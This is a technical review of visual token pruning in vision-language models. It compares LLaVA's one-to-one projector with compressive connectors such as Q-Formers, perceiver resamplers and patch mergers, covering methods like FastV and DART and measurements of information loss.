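# Visual token redundancy in vision-language models with compressive connectors

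## Visual tokens, pruning and the redundancy found in LLaVA

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can ask it about a photograph. Language models process sequences of vectors called tokens, so an image must be converted into tokens too. Each visual token is a vector that represents part of the image. Many models turn a single image into hundreds of visual tokens, often far more than the number of tokens in the user's question. Researchers have found that deleting a large share of the visual tokens has little effect on some models' answers. They call this deletion token pruning and describe the deleted tokens as redundant.

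Much of the evidence for visual token redundancy comes from LLaVA, an open family of models that gives each small image patch its own token. Many other models compress the image before passing it to the language model, and it is far less clear whether their tokens are as redundant.

### From image to visual tokens

*A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline as an encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder g turns an image X into patch features, Z = g(X), with one vector for each small square of the image. The projector P, a type of connector, turns those features into visual tokens, H = P(Z), which have the same width as the language model's text vectors. The language model receives H together with the text and generates its answer one token at a time.

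The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 (2023) is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patch features. LLaVA-1.5 takes these features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, according to *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026). The connector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that converts each patch feature separately into one visual token. Because this one-to-one projector doesn't reduce the number of tokens, the language model receives all 576, along with any repetition the encoder leaves in its features.

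The length matters because every layer of the language model processes every token. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the work of one layer at

4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

floating-point operations, where n is the number of tokens, d the width of a token vector and m the inner width of the layer's feed-forward network. Papers on pruning tend to stress the quadratic middle term. At LLaVA-1.5's length it is small, though. With d = 4,096 and m = 11,008, the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter version, 576 tokens put only about 3% of the work into that term, and cost rises almost in proportion to the token count. The term grows to about 13% at 2,880 tokens, the maximum for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that splits a large image into as many as five views.

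Pruning saves less time in practice than the operation counts suggest. Shin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM*, timed LLaVA-NeXT-7B on one NVIDIA V100 and found that 679 of 728 milliseconds per query went into prefill, the pass over the whole input before the first word of the answer. Cutting the visual tokens from 2,880 to 320 reduced the language model's prefill operations by a factor of 7.7 and the total time, including pruning, by a factor of 3.2. The key-value cache, which stores intermediate vectors for every visual token at every layer, shrank from 1,542 to 200 megabytes.

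### Three meanings of "redundant"

The claim that visual tokens are redundant can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One claim is that two visual tokens are duplicates, with vectors so similar that either token can replace the other. A researcher can check this by comparing the vectors, without asking the model a question.

Another concerns disuse, meaning that a token has little effect on the model's output. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and several other models into three groups. "Alive" tokens, about 60%, carry content specific to the image. "Sink" tokens are nearly the same for every image, and some of them receive a great deal of attention inside the language model. "Dead" tokens also vary little between images and receive little attention. The paper reports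 that removing the sink and dead tokens does not reduce performance. Removing only the sink tokens changed the average score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 52.7 to 52.8.

Sink tokens show that a model can attend heavily to a token that contributes nothing about the picture. The reverse error is possible too. In a transformer, attention is a weighted average: each position collects content from other positions, with weights that sum to one. He, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability*, work out what happens to that average when one token disappears. For a single attention head and a single receiving position, the output shifts by

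a/(1 − a) · ‖V − Y‖,

where a is the weight on the deleted token, V the content it contributed and Y the output before deletion. A token with a modest weight can therefore matter if its content is unusual, and a token with a large weight may be cheap to lose if its content matches the average. Timing matters as well. When the authors deleted the same low-attention quarter of visual tokens at different depths in a LLaVA model and in Qwen3.5, waiting until layer 8 cut the error in the final hidden states by 31.4% on average, compared with deletion before the language model. It also matters which other tokens go. On LLaVA, as the deleted share grew from 25% to 75%, about 31% of the tokens most worth restoring changed places with others.

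The remaining claim, recoverability, is that pruning hurts the finished model but retraining under the same pruning rule repairs the damage. In *Rescuing Your Pruning*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained 36 combinations of model, pruning method and token budget on about 282,000 examples. In one severe case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 10% of the tokens left, retraining raised the score on tasks that require reading text from 25.6% to 61.4% of the unpruned model's, and the score on general questions and reasoning from 81.4% to 97.5%. Yin and colleagues attribute part of a pruned model's loss to a mismatch between the shortened input and what the model saw in training, and the rest to evidence that pruning discarded. The extra training data can also teach new skills, so a before-and-after comparison somewhat overstates the repair.

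An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a photograph of a house front produces six visual tokens: three of plain blue sky with nearly identical vectors, one of a bicycle, and two of the house number 47, with one digit in each. If a user asks for the house number, the sky tokens are both duplicates and idle for this question, so all three can be removed. The bicycle token is just as idle, but a rule based on similarity will keep it because it is unlike the others. If the user instead asks whether the sky is clear, the sky tokens are still duplicates but no longer idle, so the model needs one of them to answer and the other two can be removed.

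The model uses each digit token, and no other token duplicates it, so deleting the token for the 7 will probably produce a wrong answer. Retraining might help, because every patch exchanges information with the others inside the vision encoder, and the token for the 4 may therefore contain some information about the 7. The original model wasn't trained to extract the 7 from that token, but a retrained model might learn to. If the remaining tokens contain no information about the 7, retraining can only improve the model's guess.

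### FastV: pruning by attention

Chen and colleagues based FastV, their 2024 pruning method, on the observation that the model makes little use of its visual tokens. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs drawn from captioning, question answering, embodied reasoning and exam-style tasks. For each generated token, they added up the attention going to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input), the image, the user's instruction and the output so far. They then divided each sum by the number of tokens in that group to get the average attention per token.

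Image tokens made up 64% of the input and ranked last on this measure. In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a system prompt token. In the remaining 30 layers, it received 0.21% as much, while the system prompt received 85% of all attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather the relevant image content into a few "anchor" tokens outside the image, which the later layers then use. With the first half of the system prompt deleted, the model scored 17.5 on the captioning benchmark Nocaps, compared with 100.1 under FastV's ordinary pruning of image tokens. This shows that the model depends on the deleted tokens, but not that they store image content, since text-only language models rely on their opening tokens in much the same way.

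FastV has two settings, a layer K and a ratio R. The model runs its first K layers on the full sequence. At layer K, FastV computes the average attention that each visual token receives from all other tokens, ranks the visual tokens by this number and deletes the lowest R per cent. The later layers process only the survivors. With K = 2 and R = 50%, LLaVA-1.5-7B carries 576 visual tokens through two layers and 288 through the other thirty. If C(n) is the cost of a layer with n tokens, T the number of layers and n′ the number left after pruning, the saving is

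1 − [K·C(n) + (T − K)·C(n′)] / [T·C(n)],

or about 45% in this setting. The method is training-free: it leaves the weights of the finished model as they are.

At that setting, the average score of LLaVA-1.5-7B over two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 69.7. Deleting 75% of the visual tokens lowered it to 67.1, and deleting 90% lowered it to 55.2. The loss at 90% was uneven across tasks. Nocaps fell from 99.8 to 72.1, while MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, stayed at about 35. Chen and colleagues also tried deleting a random half of the visual tokens at the same layer. On a LLaVA-1.5 that they had retrained themselves, random deletion scored 99.5 on Nocaps and 78.2 on the question-answering set A-OKVQA, compared with 100.1 and 78.4 for deletion by attention ranking. At a ratio of one half, the ranking added little, and scores held up mainly because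 the tokens were redundant.

### DART: pruning by duplication

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models* against using attention scores to choose which visual tokens to keep. They object that the scores favour tokens late in the sequence, which correspond to the lower right of the image. When one of two similar tokens is removed, the other should also become more valuable, but in a fixed ranking its score stays the same. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention also doesn't expose the scores that FastV needs. With 88.9% of visual tokens removed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, FastV and SparseVLM, another attention-based method, did worse than random deletion.

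Their alternative, DART, looks for duplication. After the second layer of the language model it picks a handful of pivot tokens, eight in the main experiments, by the size of their key vectors (the vectors against which attention compares other tokens). It then computes a duplication score between each pivot p and each visual token x, which is their cosine similarity:

dup(p, x) = p·x / (‖p‖ ‖x‖).

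The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each pivot, DART sets a threshold that fits the desired reduction ratio and keeps the tokens that score below it. The final set consists of the pivots and every token kept for at least one of them. For example, with a pivot (1, 0), the tokens (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) score about 0.99, 0.6 and 0. If only two of these three tokens can stay, DART drops the first because it is nearly the same as the pivot.

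DART needs little computation because it compares tokens only with the pivots, not with one another, but it can keep two near-identical tokens if both differ from the pivots. Wen and colleagues also derive a bound on how much pruning can change the model's output. If every token vector has length at most B and the output changes at most L times as fast as the set of input tokens, the output changes by no more than L·B·√(2(1 − ε)), where ε is the similarity threshold. The derivation needs tokens of roughly equal length, because vectors of different lengths can point the same way and still lie far apart, so the bound is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

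The experiments on pivot choice are stronger evidence of redundancy. With 128 tokens kept, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained between 94.9% and 97.2% of its performance under all seven ways of choosing pivots, including random choice and choosing the least attended tokens. On the benchmark MME, the tokens kept by two of these strategies overlapped by less than half on average. Many different subsets of LLaVA's tokens evidently give nearly the same performance, as one would expect if the tokens duplicate each other.

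### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Pruning studies commonly report the reduction ratio and relative performance. The reduction ratio is the share of a model's own visual tokens that pruning removes, so keeping 192 of 576 is a reduction of 66.7%. Relative performance is the pruned model's score divided by the unpruned model's score on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. The table gives relative performance for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its ten-benchmark columns come from Wen and colleagues (2025), and its eight-benchmark columns come from Shin and colleagues (2026), whose own method is ST-Pruner. Shin and colleagues' average for FastV at 192 tokens leaves out one benchmark.

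| Tokens kept | Reduction ratio | FastV, ten benchmarks | DART, ten benchmarks | FastV, eight benchmarks | ST-Pruner, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 66.7% | 91.2% | 98.8% | 89.9% | 99.2% |
| 128 | 77.8% | 86.4% | 98.0% | 85.2% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 88.9% | 77.3% | 93.7% | 74.5% | 96.3% |

At 64 tokens, DART removes eight in nine visual tokens without retraining, with an average loss of 6.3%. Results like this made pruning popular, but the averages need to be read with care. FastV's average at 64 tokens differs by nearly three points between the two papers, largely because they average over different tests. Within the ten-benchmark average, FastV's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in the image, fell from 85.9 to 48.0, while its score on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, rose slightly. DART scored 73.9 on POPE, still a loss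 of 14%.

The token budgets also differ slightly, because FastV and DART delete tokens after layer 2, while ST-Pruner deletes them before the language model. With FastV or DART, a model that keeps 64 tokens still processes all 576 in the first two layers, so it averages 96 per layer. ST-Pruner chooses which patches to keep by combining how much each contributes to the dominant patterns in the encoder's features with how relevant it is to the question.

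Other recent selectors perform similarly. The method in *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* keeps 95.4% of performance with 11.1% of the tokens, and ApET, another 2026 method, keeps 96.1% with the same share of tokens in the comparison by Shin and colleagues. These selection rules are very different but score within a point of each other, which suggests that the redundancy lies largely in LLaVA-1.5's tokens, although FastV shows that a poor rule can still fail to exploit it.

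Pruning does reduce performance more at tighter token budgets. *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) reports that at 32 tokens, a reduction of 94.4%, DART keeps 88.6% of the unpruned model's performance and the rival method VisionZip keeps 88.4%. The paper reports 99.7% for its own method. But its pruned model scores 70.6 on the benchmark MMBench, while the unpruned one scores 64.7. A gain that large raises doubts about whether the two runs are comparable, so the 99.7% figure needs independent confirmation.

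### The same ratio in a different model

All of these ratios start from 576 tokens for 576 patches. A compressive connector outputs fewer visual tokens than it receives patch features, so pruning starts from a smaller number. If a connector merged each 2 × 2 block of the same patches into one token, the language model would receive 144 tokens, as many as LLaVA-1.5 has left after losing 75% of its own. Removing 88.9% of the tokens would then leave 16, or one for every 36 patches, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 it leaves 64, or one for every nine. Papers report both reductions as the same percentage because they count only the tokens removed after the connector.

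Wen and colleagues found DART somewhat weaker on Qwen2-VL, which merges neighbouring patches, and on MiniCPM-V 2.6, which condenses the image through learned queries. They attributed this to each token carrying more information. A connector may already have removed the duplication that lets LLaVA be pruned with little loss of accuracy. It may also have discarded detail while leaving its outputs similar to one another, in which case pruning would still look harmless, but only because the information was lost earlier. This raises the question of which happens in which models.

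## How Q-Formers, resamplers and patch mergers compress an image

Compressive connectors reduce the number of image tokens in one of two ways. Learned-query connectors use a fixed set of trained vectors, each of which can gather content from anywhere in the image. Spatial-merge connectors combine the features of neighboring patches. The two designs differ in how many tokens a large image produces and in whether each token corresponds to a known part of the image, and both differences matter for methods that delete tokens.

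### The Q-Former

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former, short for Querying Transformer, to link an image encoder to a language model without retraining either. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder and a 224 × 224 pixel image, the Q-Former receives 257 features of width 1,024, with one for each square of a 16 × 16 grid and one for the whole image. It outputs 32 vectors of width 768.

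Those 32 vectors start out as queries, which are parameters of the model and therefore identical for every image. They pick up the content of a particular image through cross-attention. With M queries and N patch features, one attention head computes

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where Q is an M × d matrix computed from the queries, K and V are N × d matrices computed from the patch features, and d is the width of the head. The softmax turns each row of the M × N matrix QKᵀ / √d into one query's attention weights over the patches, so Z has M rows however large N is. A bigger image gives the queries more to average over, but the language model still receives 32 tokens.

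The Q-Former starts from the weights of BERT-base, a text model, and adds new cross-attention layers in every other block, for a total of 188 million parameters. The queries also exchange information through self-attention in each block, which allows different queries to represent different parts of the image. A linear layer then converts the 32 outputs to the language model's width, and they go before the user's text.

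The information the queries extract depends on how Li and colleagues trained them. In the first stage, before any language model is attached, the Q-Former processes both images and captions and is trained on three objectives together. The first compares the caption's vector with each of the 32 query outputs and uses the highest similarity as the match between image and caption. The second is to classify whether a caption belongs to an image. The third is to generate the caption. The caption's words have no direct access to the patch features, so all the visual information used to generate them must pass through the queries. All three objectives reward extracting content that captions mention, but they do little to train the queries to keep details that captions usually omit, such as the small print on a label.

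BLIP-2 produces the same 32 tokens for an image whatever the user asks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also gives the Q-Former the user's instruction. The instruction's tokens interact with the queries in the self-attention layers and so influence what the queries then collect from the image. Dai and colleagues started from BLIP-2's weights and tuned only the Q-Former. In a version built on the language model FlanT5-XL, withholding the instruction from the Q-Former lowered accuracy from 70.4 to 63.4 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 48.4 to 45.9 on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. InstructBLIP's connector therefore does in advance some of the selection that question-aware pruning does in LLaVA.

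### Perceiver resamplers

The perceiver resampler is simpler and slightly older than the Q-Former. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) used one with 64 queries and six layers. It takes a grid of image features of any size, flattened into a list of N vectors, and returns 64 vectors. In each layer, the keys and values come from both the image features and the queries, N + 64 rows in all, so a single attention step passes information from the image to the queries and between the queries. The Q-Former uses separate layers for these two operations.

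Flamingo's language model attends to the 64 vectors through cross-attention layers inserted between its frozen layers. The vectors are not part of the input sequence, so deleting some of them would not shorten it as it does in LLaVA. Most later models with a resampler place its outputs in the input sequence, next to the text, so their pruning results are easier to compare with LLaVA's.

*What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) describes Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face with a resampler that turns 729 patch features into 64 visual tokens. In training runs comparing token counts, 64 tokens gave an average score of 71.7 over four benchmarks, and 128 gave 71.2. Each run lasted only 6,000 steps and only one of the benchmarks tests reading, so the result is weak evidence that 64 tokens are enough in general. Laurençon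 and colleagues suggest that more tokens might help after much longer training. For images with small text, Idefics2 can cut the picture into four crops and encode them along with the original, which raises the count to 5 × 64 = 320 tokens.

When the output length is fixed, the compression ratio grows with the size of the image. Idefics2 compresses 729 features into 64 tokens, or about 11 features per token. For larger images, *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) gives a factor of 77, which corresponds to roughly 4,900 features for the same 64 tokens. It notes that performance held up on most tasks but not on those that involve a lot of reading.

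Alibaba's first Qwen-VL uses a lighter connector with a single cross-attention layer and about 80 million parameters, which always outputs 256 tokens (Bai, Bai et al., 2023, *Qwen-VL*). In the first training stage, at 224 × 224 pixels, the encoder also produces 256 features, so the connector reorganises them without reducing their number. Compression begins when the resolution rises to 448 × 448 and the encoder produces 1,024 features. Bai and colleagues chose 256 queries by comparing training losses at the lower resolution, where very small and very large numbers of queries both slowed convergence. They also considered that too few queries would lose more information at the higher resolution, but they report no benchmark scores for the alternatives.

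MiniCPM-V, a family of small models for phones and laptops, avoids extreme ratios by cutting large images into slices and compressing each slice separately. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM-V*, first compute how many slices an image needs,

N = ⌈(W_I × H_I) / (W_v × H_v)⌉,

where W_I and H_I are the image's width and height and W_v and H_v are those of the images on which the encoder was pretrained. They then pick the arrangement of rows and columns that gives slices closest to the encoder's usual shape. An image of 1,344 × 896 pixels and an encoder that works at 448 × 448 give N = 6, and three columns by two rows produce perfect squares. The whole image, scaled down, is added as a seventh slice.

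One cross-attention layer reduces the 1,024 features from each slice to 64 tokens in the first two versions of MiniCPM-V and to 96 in MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In the example, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 reduces 7,168 features to 672 tokens. The number of tokens grows with the size of the image, but the number of features per token stays about the same.

### Pixel shuffle, patch mergers and pooling

Spatial merging has no queries. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LaCo*, write out the shapes for pixel shuffle with a factor r. The N = H × W features of width C form a grid, and the operation groups the grid into blocks of r × r and strings the features of each block together:

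H × W × C → (H/r) × (W/r) × r²C.

There are now N/r² features, each of width r²C. A small MLP then maps each one to the input width of the next part of the model. The rearrangement is strictly pixel *unshuffle*, since the original pixel shuffle moves numbers the other way, from the width of a vector into the grid, but papers use both names.

A small case shows what happens. Number the patches of a 4 × 4 grid from 1 to 16, row by row. With r = 2, the first merged token takes patches 1, 2, 5 and 6, the top left corner of the image, and not patches 1 to 4, which form the top row. If C = 2 and these four patches have the features (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 1), the result is

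(1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, 1).

Pixel shuffle rearranges the 16 features of width 2 into 4 features of width 8. Both arrangements contain the same 32 numbers, so the step is reversible, and any information loss happens in the MLP.

If x₁ to x₄ are the four features, the MLP's first layer computes

W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + W₄x₄ + b

and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Each corner of the block has its own weight matrix, so the token can record which feature came from which corner. Average pooling, a simpler way to merge, has no such freedom. It replaces the four features with their mean, here (1.75, 1.25), and the mean stays the same if two patches change places.

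Patch mergers work like pixel shuffle. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that the connector in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL (2025) concatenates four adjacent patch features and applies a two-layer MLP. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the connector turns 576 features of width 1,280 into 144 tokens of width 3,584. For each token, the MLP therefore maps 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 numbers to 3,584.

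Google's Gemma 3 (2025) uses average pooling. Its encoder splits an 896 × 896 image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, and pooling averages each 4 × 4 block into one vector, which reduces the grid to 16 × 16 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A linear layer then projects the 256 vectors to the language model's width.

A patch merger compresses every image by the same ratio, so larger images produce more tokens. Qwen2.5-VL processes images at their original resolution, so a 336 × 336 image produces 144 tokens and a 1,344 × 1,344 image produces 2,304. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 divides the larger image into ten slices and produces 960 tokens. Even after merging, a large image can give the language model more tokens than LLaVA-1.5 ever produces.

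### Which Qwen has which connector

Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models have similar names but different connectors, and confusing them matters for the evidence on pruning. Qwen-VL (2023) has a resampler, while Qwen2-VL (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL have a patch merger. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) builds on Qwen2-VL-2B but attributes to it the 2023 model's adapter, a single cross-attention layer with 256 outputs. *LaCo* (Liu et al.) uses the name QwenVL for both designs, listing it among models with a Q-Former in one passage and describing its MLP for merging neighbouring tokens in another.

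A pruning result on "Qwen-VL" can't be treated as evidence about learned queries until it is clear which version was tested, because the pruning literature's results on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL concern merged patches.

### Connectors in models of 2025 and 2026

Spatial merging has become the usual choice. In *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-Time Regression*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the MLP merger widely used and test their own against it. Liu and colleagues report that InternVL, a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses pixel shuffle. *Counting Circuits* describes Qwen3-VL as having no Q-Former or intermediate cross-attention.

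MiniCPM-V is the main exception. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) keeps the resampler, which turns a 448 × 448 image into 64 tokens, and notes that most models with pixel unshuffle and an MLP need 256 for the same image. For video, the queries read several frames together. Six frames of 448 × 448 pixels yield 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 features, which the resampler reduces to 64 tokens, a factor of 96.

The table gives the figures for a single image, or for a single slice in MiniCPM-V.

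| Model | Year | Connector | Patch features in | Visual tokens out | Features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2023 | Q-Former | 257 | 32 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-VL, 448 × 448 | 2023 | resampler, one layer | 1,024 | 256 | 4.0 |
| Idefics2 | 2024 | resampler | 729 | 64 | 11.4 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | 2024 | resampler, one layer | 1,024 | 96 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 336 × 336 | 2025 | patch merger | 576 | 144 | 4.0 |
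| Gemma 3 | 2025 | average pooling | 4,096 | 256 | 16.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 2025 | resampler | 1,024 | 64 | 16.0 |

The type of connector doesn't determine how much it compresses an image. Gemma 3's average pooling compresses four times as much as Qwen-VL's resampler, which has the same compression ratio as Qwen2.5-VL's patch merger. If pruning hurts Idefics2 more than Qwen2.5-VL, the cause could be Idefics2's learned queries or its higher compression ratio, and comparing these two models alone can't show which.

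Some recent work moves the merge into the vision encoder, so that its later layers process fewer features. Liu and colleagues do this with pixel shuffle, and *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) studies it at 16 features per token. Merging earlier speeds up the encoder as well as the language model, but *LLaVA-UHD v4* notes that it risks discarding features the language model needs. In such a model, counting the features that enter the connector understates how much the image has been compressed.

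### How much the output can hold

Comparing token counts alone overstates the compression, because a connector's output tokens are usually wider than its input features. Multiplying the number of vectors by their width gives a fairer comparison. The dimensions below come from Li and colleagues' *Lost in Embeddings*.

| Model | Numbers in | Numbers out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 | 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 | 4 times more |
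| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 = 663,552 | 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 | 2.5 times fewer |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 = 737,280 | 144 × 3,584 = 516,096 | 1.4 times fewer |

In this example, Idefics2's connector reduces the number of vectors by a factor of nine but the number of values in them by a factor of only 2.5, because each output token has more dimensions than an input feature. Qwen2.5-VL's connector likewise cuts the number of vectors by three quarters but the number of values by less than a third.

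These products set only an upper limit on how much information the tokens contain. LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it receives, but it computes them all from the original 1,024 per patch, so the extra width adds no information about the image. BLIP-2's connector reduces the encoder's 257 × 1,024 numbers by a factor of 10.7, to 32 × 768 = 24,576. Its last layer then widens each of the 32 vectors to fit the language model, but this can't recover any information lost in the reduction.

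In principle, Idefics2's 64 tokens have room for every pixel of a 336 × 336 image, the size that gives 576 features with patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Stored at 16 bits each, the tokens' 262,144 numbers take up 524,288 bytes, while the uncompressed image takes up 338,688. BLIP-2's 24,576 numbers take up 49,152 bytes, about a third of the 150,528 in an uncompressed 224 × 224 image. They can't reproduce every possible image exactly, but an ordinary photograph of that size saved as a JPEG often needs fewer bytes.

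When such a model fails to read a street sign, its tokens often had enough room for the letters, but the connector may never have learned to pass them on because its training rewarded it for producing useful text. A high token count can also hide repetition, since 64 nearly identical tokens would score as well in the table as 64 different ones. Li and colleagues therefore measure information loss directly, by trying to reconstruct the patch features from the tokens.

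The table also omits the number of parameters each connector uses. Li and colleagues count 743 million in Idefics2's connector, compared with 45 million in Qwen2.5-VL's and 21 million in LLaVA's. Connectors with learned queries can be smaller than Idefics2's, and Qwen-VL's has 80 million parameters. But learned queries must be trained to attend to the right parts of the image, while a patch merger groups patches by their position in the grid.

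### Where in the image a token comes from

Each merged token corresponds to a known block of the image. With 2 × 2 merging and 14-pixel patches, the block is 28 × 28 pixels, and in Gemma 3 it is 56 × 56. The token also carries information from other parts of the image, because patches exchange information inside the vision encoder. The language model can still use the block's position. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, gives visual tokens position codes that reflect their place in the image. A pruning method can use the same grid to spread the tokens it keeps evenly across the image.

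Unlike a merged token, a query token does not represent a fixed region of the image. Its softmax weights over the patches change with every image, so query 17 might represent a face in one photograph and a stretch of road in the next. Deleting a merged token removes the direct representation of a particular square, but the information lost with a query token depends on the image and may come from several places at once.

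*DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined a Q-Former that reduces 576 features to 64, tracing each query's influence back to the image patches. Queries responded to content such as a zebra, the texture of its coat or the distant background, and some responded to nearly the same content as others. These maps illustrate individual images and don't measure how much positional information the tokens retain. The paper's training comparison is more informative on that point. Replacing earlier compressive connectors with average pooling raised scores by 7.1% on localization tasks, but by only 0.9% on general benchmarks. Location seems to be among the things that learned queries convey least well, at least with the modest training in that experiment.

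Designers of resamplers have tried to restore position information. Alayrac and colleagues found that explicit spatial codes brought no improvement in Flamingo, and they suspect that its convolutional encoder already stores position in the features. Bai and colleagues add two-dimensional position codes to the queries and keys in Qwen-VL, and Yao, Yu and colleagues also give MiniCPM-V's queries two-dimensional positions. Such codes can direct a query toward a region but don't confine it there. MiniCPM-V's slices fix a token's place more firmly. Markers enclose the tokens of each slice and separators divide the rows, which indicates the slice a token came from but not where in the slice its content lay.

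Qwen-VL's resampler produces 256 query tokens that evidently carry precise locations, even though none of them stands for a fixed part of the image. On RefCOCO, where a model has to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, Qwen-VL scored 89.4, ahead of the larger Shikra-13B at 87.8 and about three points behind the best specialised system of the time. Bai and colleagues trained it on about 21 million examples that link words to boxes.

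## What compression loses and what it leaves duplicated

Both types of compressive connector can produce near-duplicate tokens, even though training ought to discourage them because they are wasteful when a connector has only 64 tokens for 576 patches. A patch merger with 2 × 2 blocks removes repetition only inside each block. If clear sky fills a 4 × 4 area of the patch grid, the merger can turn 16 near-identical features into four near-identical tokens. A learned-query connector could represent the whole sky with one query, but nothing in the cross-attention formula prevents several queries from attending to the same patches and producing nearly the same vector.

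Comparing an image's tokens with each other can reveal duplication but not loss. To detect loss, a researcher compares the connector's input with its output. Most published measurements on compressive connectors concern loss.

### Whether similar images stay similar

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues measured loss in two ways on LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their k-nearest-neighbour overlap ratio checks whether images that lie close together in the encoder's features still lie close together after the connector. For an image x in a collection,

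R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k,

where N_before is the set of the k images nearest to x according to the encoder's features, and N_after is the same set according to the connector's output. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a photograph are images A, B and C before the connector and A, C and F after it. Two of the three match, so the ratio is 0.67. The final figure is the average over all images.

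Li and colleagues first average all of an image's vectors into one to save computation. The ratio therefore compares whole images and can't show whether two tokens from the same image are alike. It is also insensitive to small details, since a few letters on a sign barely change the average of several hundred vectors.

On three sets of images, with 10, 50 and 100 neighbours, the share of an image's neighbours that the connector preserved stayed below 0.62 for every model. It was around 0.5 for LLaVA and Idefics2 and around 0.1 for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's one-to-one projector keeps a token for every patch and still replaces about half of an image's neighbours, so having fewer tokens can't be the only cause of a low ratio. The ratio also depends on the distance measure. For LLaVA with ten neighbours, it was 0.55 with averaged vectors and 0.38 with the full set of vectors, normalised and compared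 by inner product.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the new neighbours were worse than the old ones. They searched CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, for the images most similar to each photograph. Recall at 5 is the percentage of searches in which the first five results include the right species.

| Model | Overlap ratio | Recall at 5 by distance, before → after | Recall at 5 by inner product, before → after |
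|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.82 → 17.22 | 24.78 → 20.49 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.81 → 25.28 | 30.98 → 25.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.74 → 26.44 | 24.23 → 26.70 |

By distance, recall fell by 21% for LLaVA and 18% for Idefics2, so on this test the resampler did no more damage than the projector that keeps every token. (The paper's text gives 41.4% for LLaVA, which matches its figures for recall at 1 by inner product.)

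Qwen2.5-VL has by far the lowest overlap, yet its recall by straight-line distance more than doubled. Its connector changed almost all of the neighbours, and the new ones were more often the right species. An overlap of 0.1 therefore doesn't show that the connector lost content. Li and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from the patch merging and from Qwen's training, which continued to update the vision encoder, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. By inner product, however, recall rose only from 24.23 to 26.70, so much of the doubling reflects how badly straight-line distance suits the encoder's features. Better bird retrieval also doesn't prove that the tokens kept everything, because an averaged vector can identify a species without recording fine detail.

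### Rebuilding the patch features

The other test in *Lost in Embeddings* works patch by patch. Li and colleagues trained a separate network f to rebuild the encoder's features from the connector's output. For the patch in row i and column j, the loss is

‖z_ij − f(H)_ij‖²,

where z_ij is the original feature and H the full set of visual tokens. If f can't rebuild a feature, the tokens may no longer contain it. For LLaVA, f was a three-layer MLP with 27 million parameters. Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL change the number of vectors, so for them Li and colleagues used 16-layer transformers with about 840 million parameters. They trained all three on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

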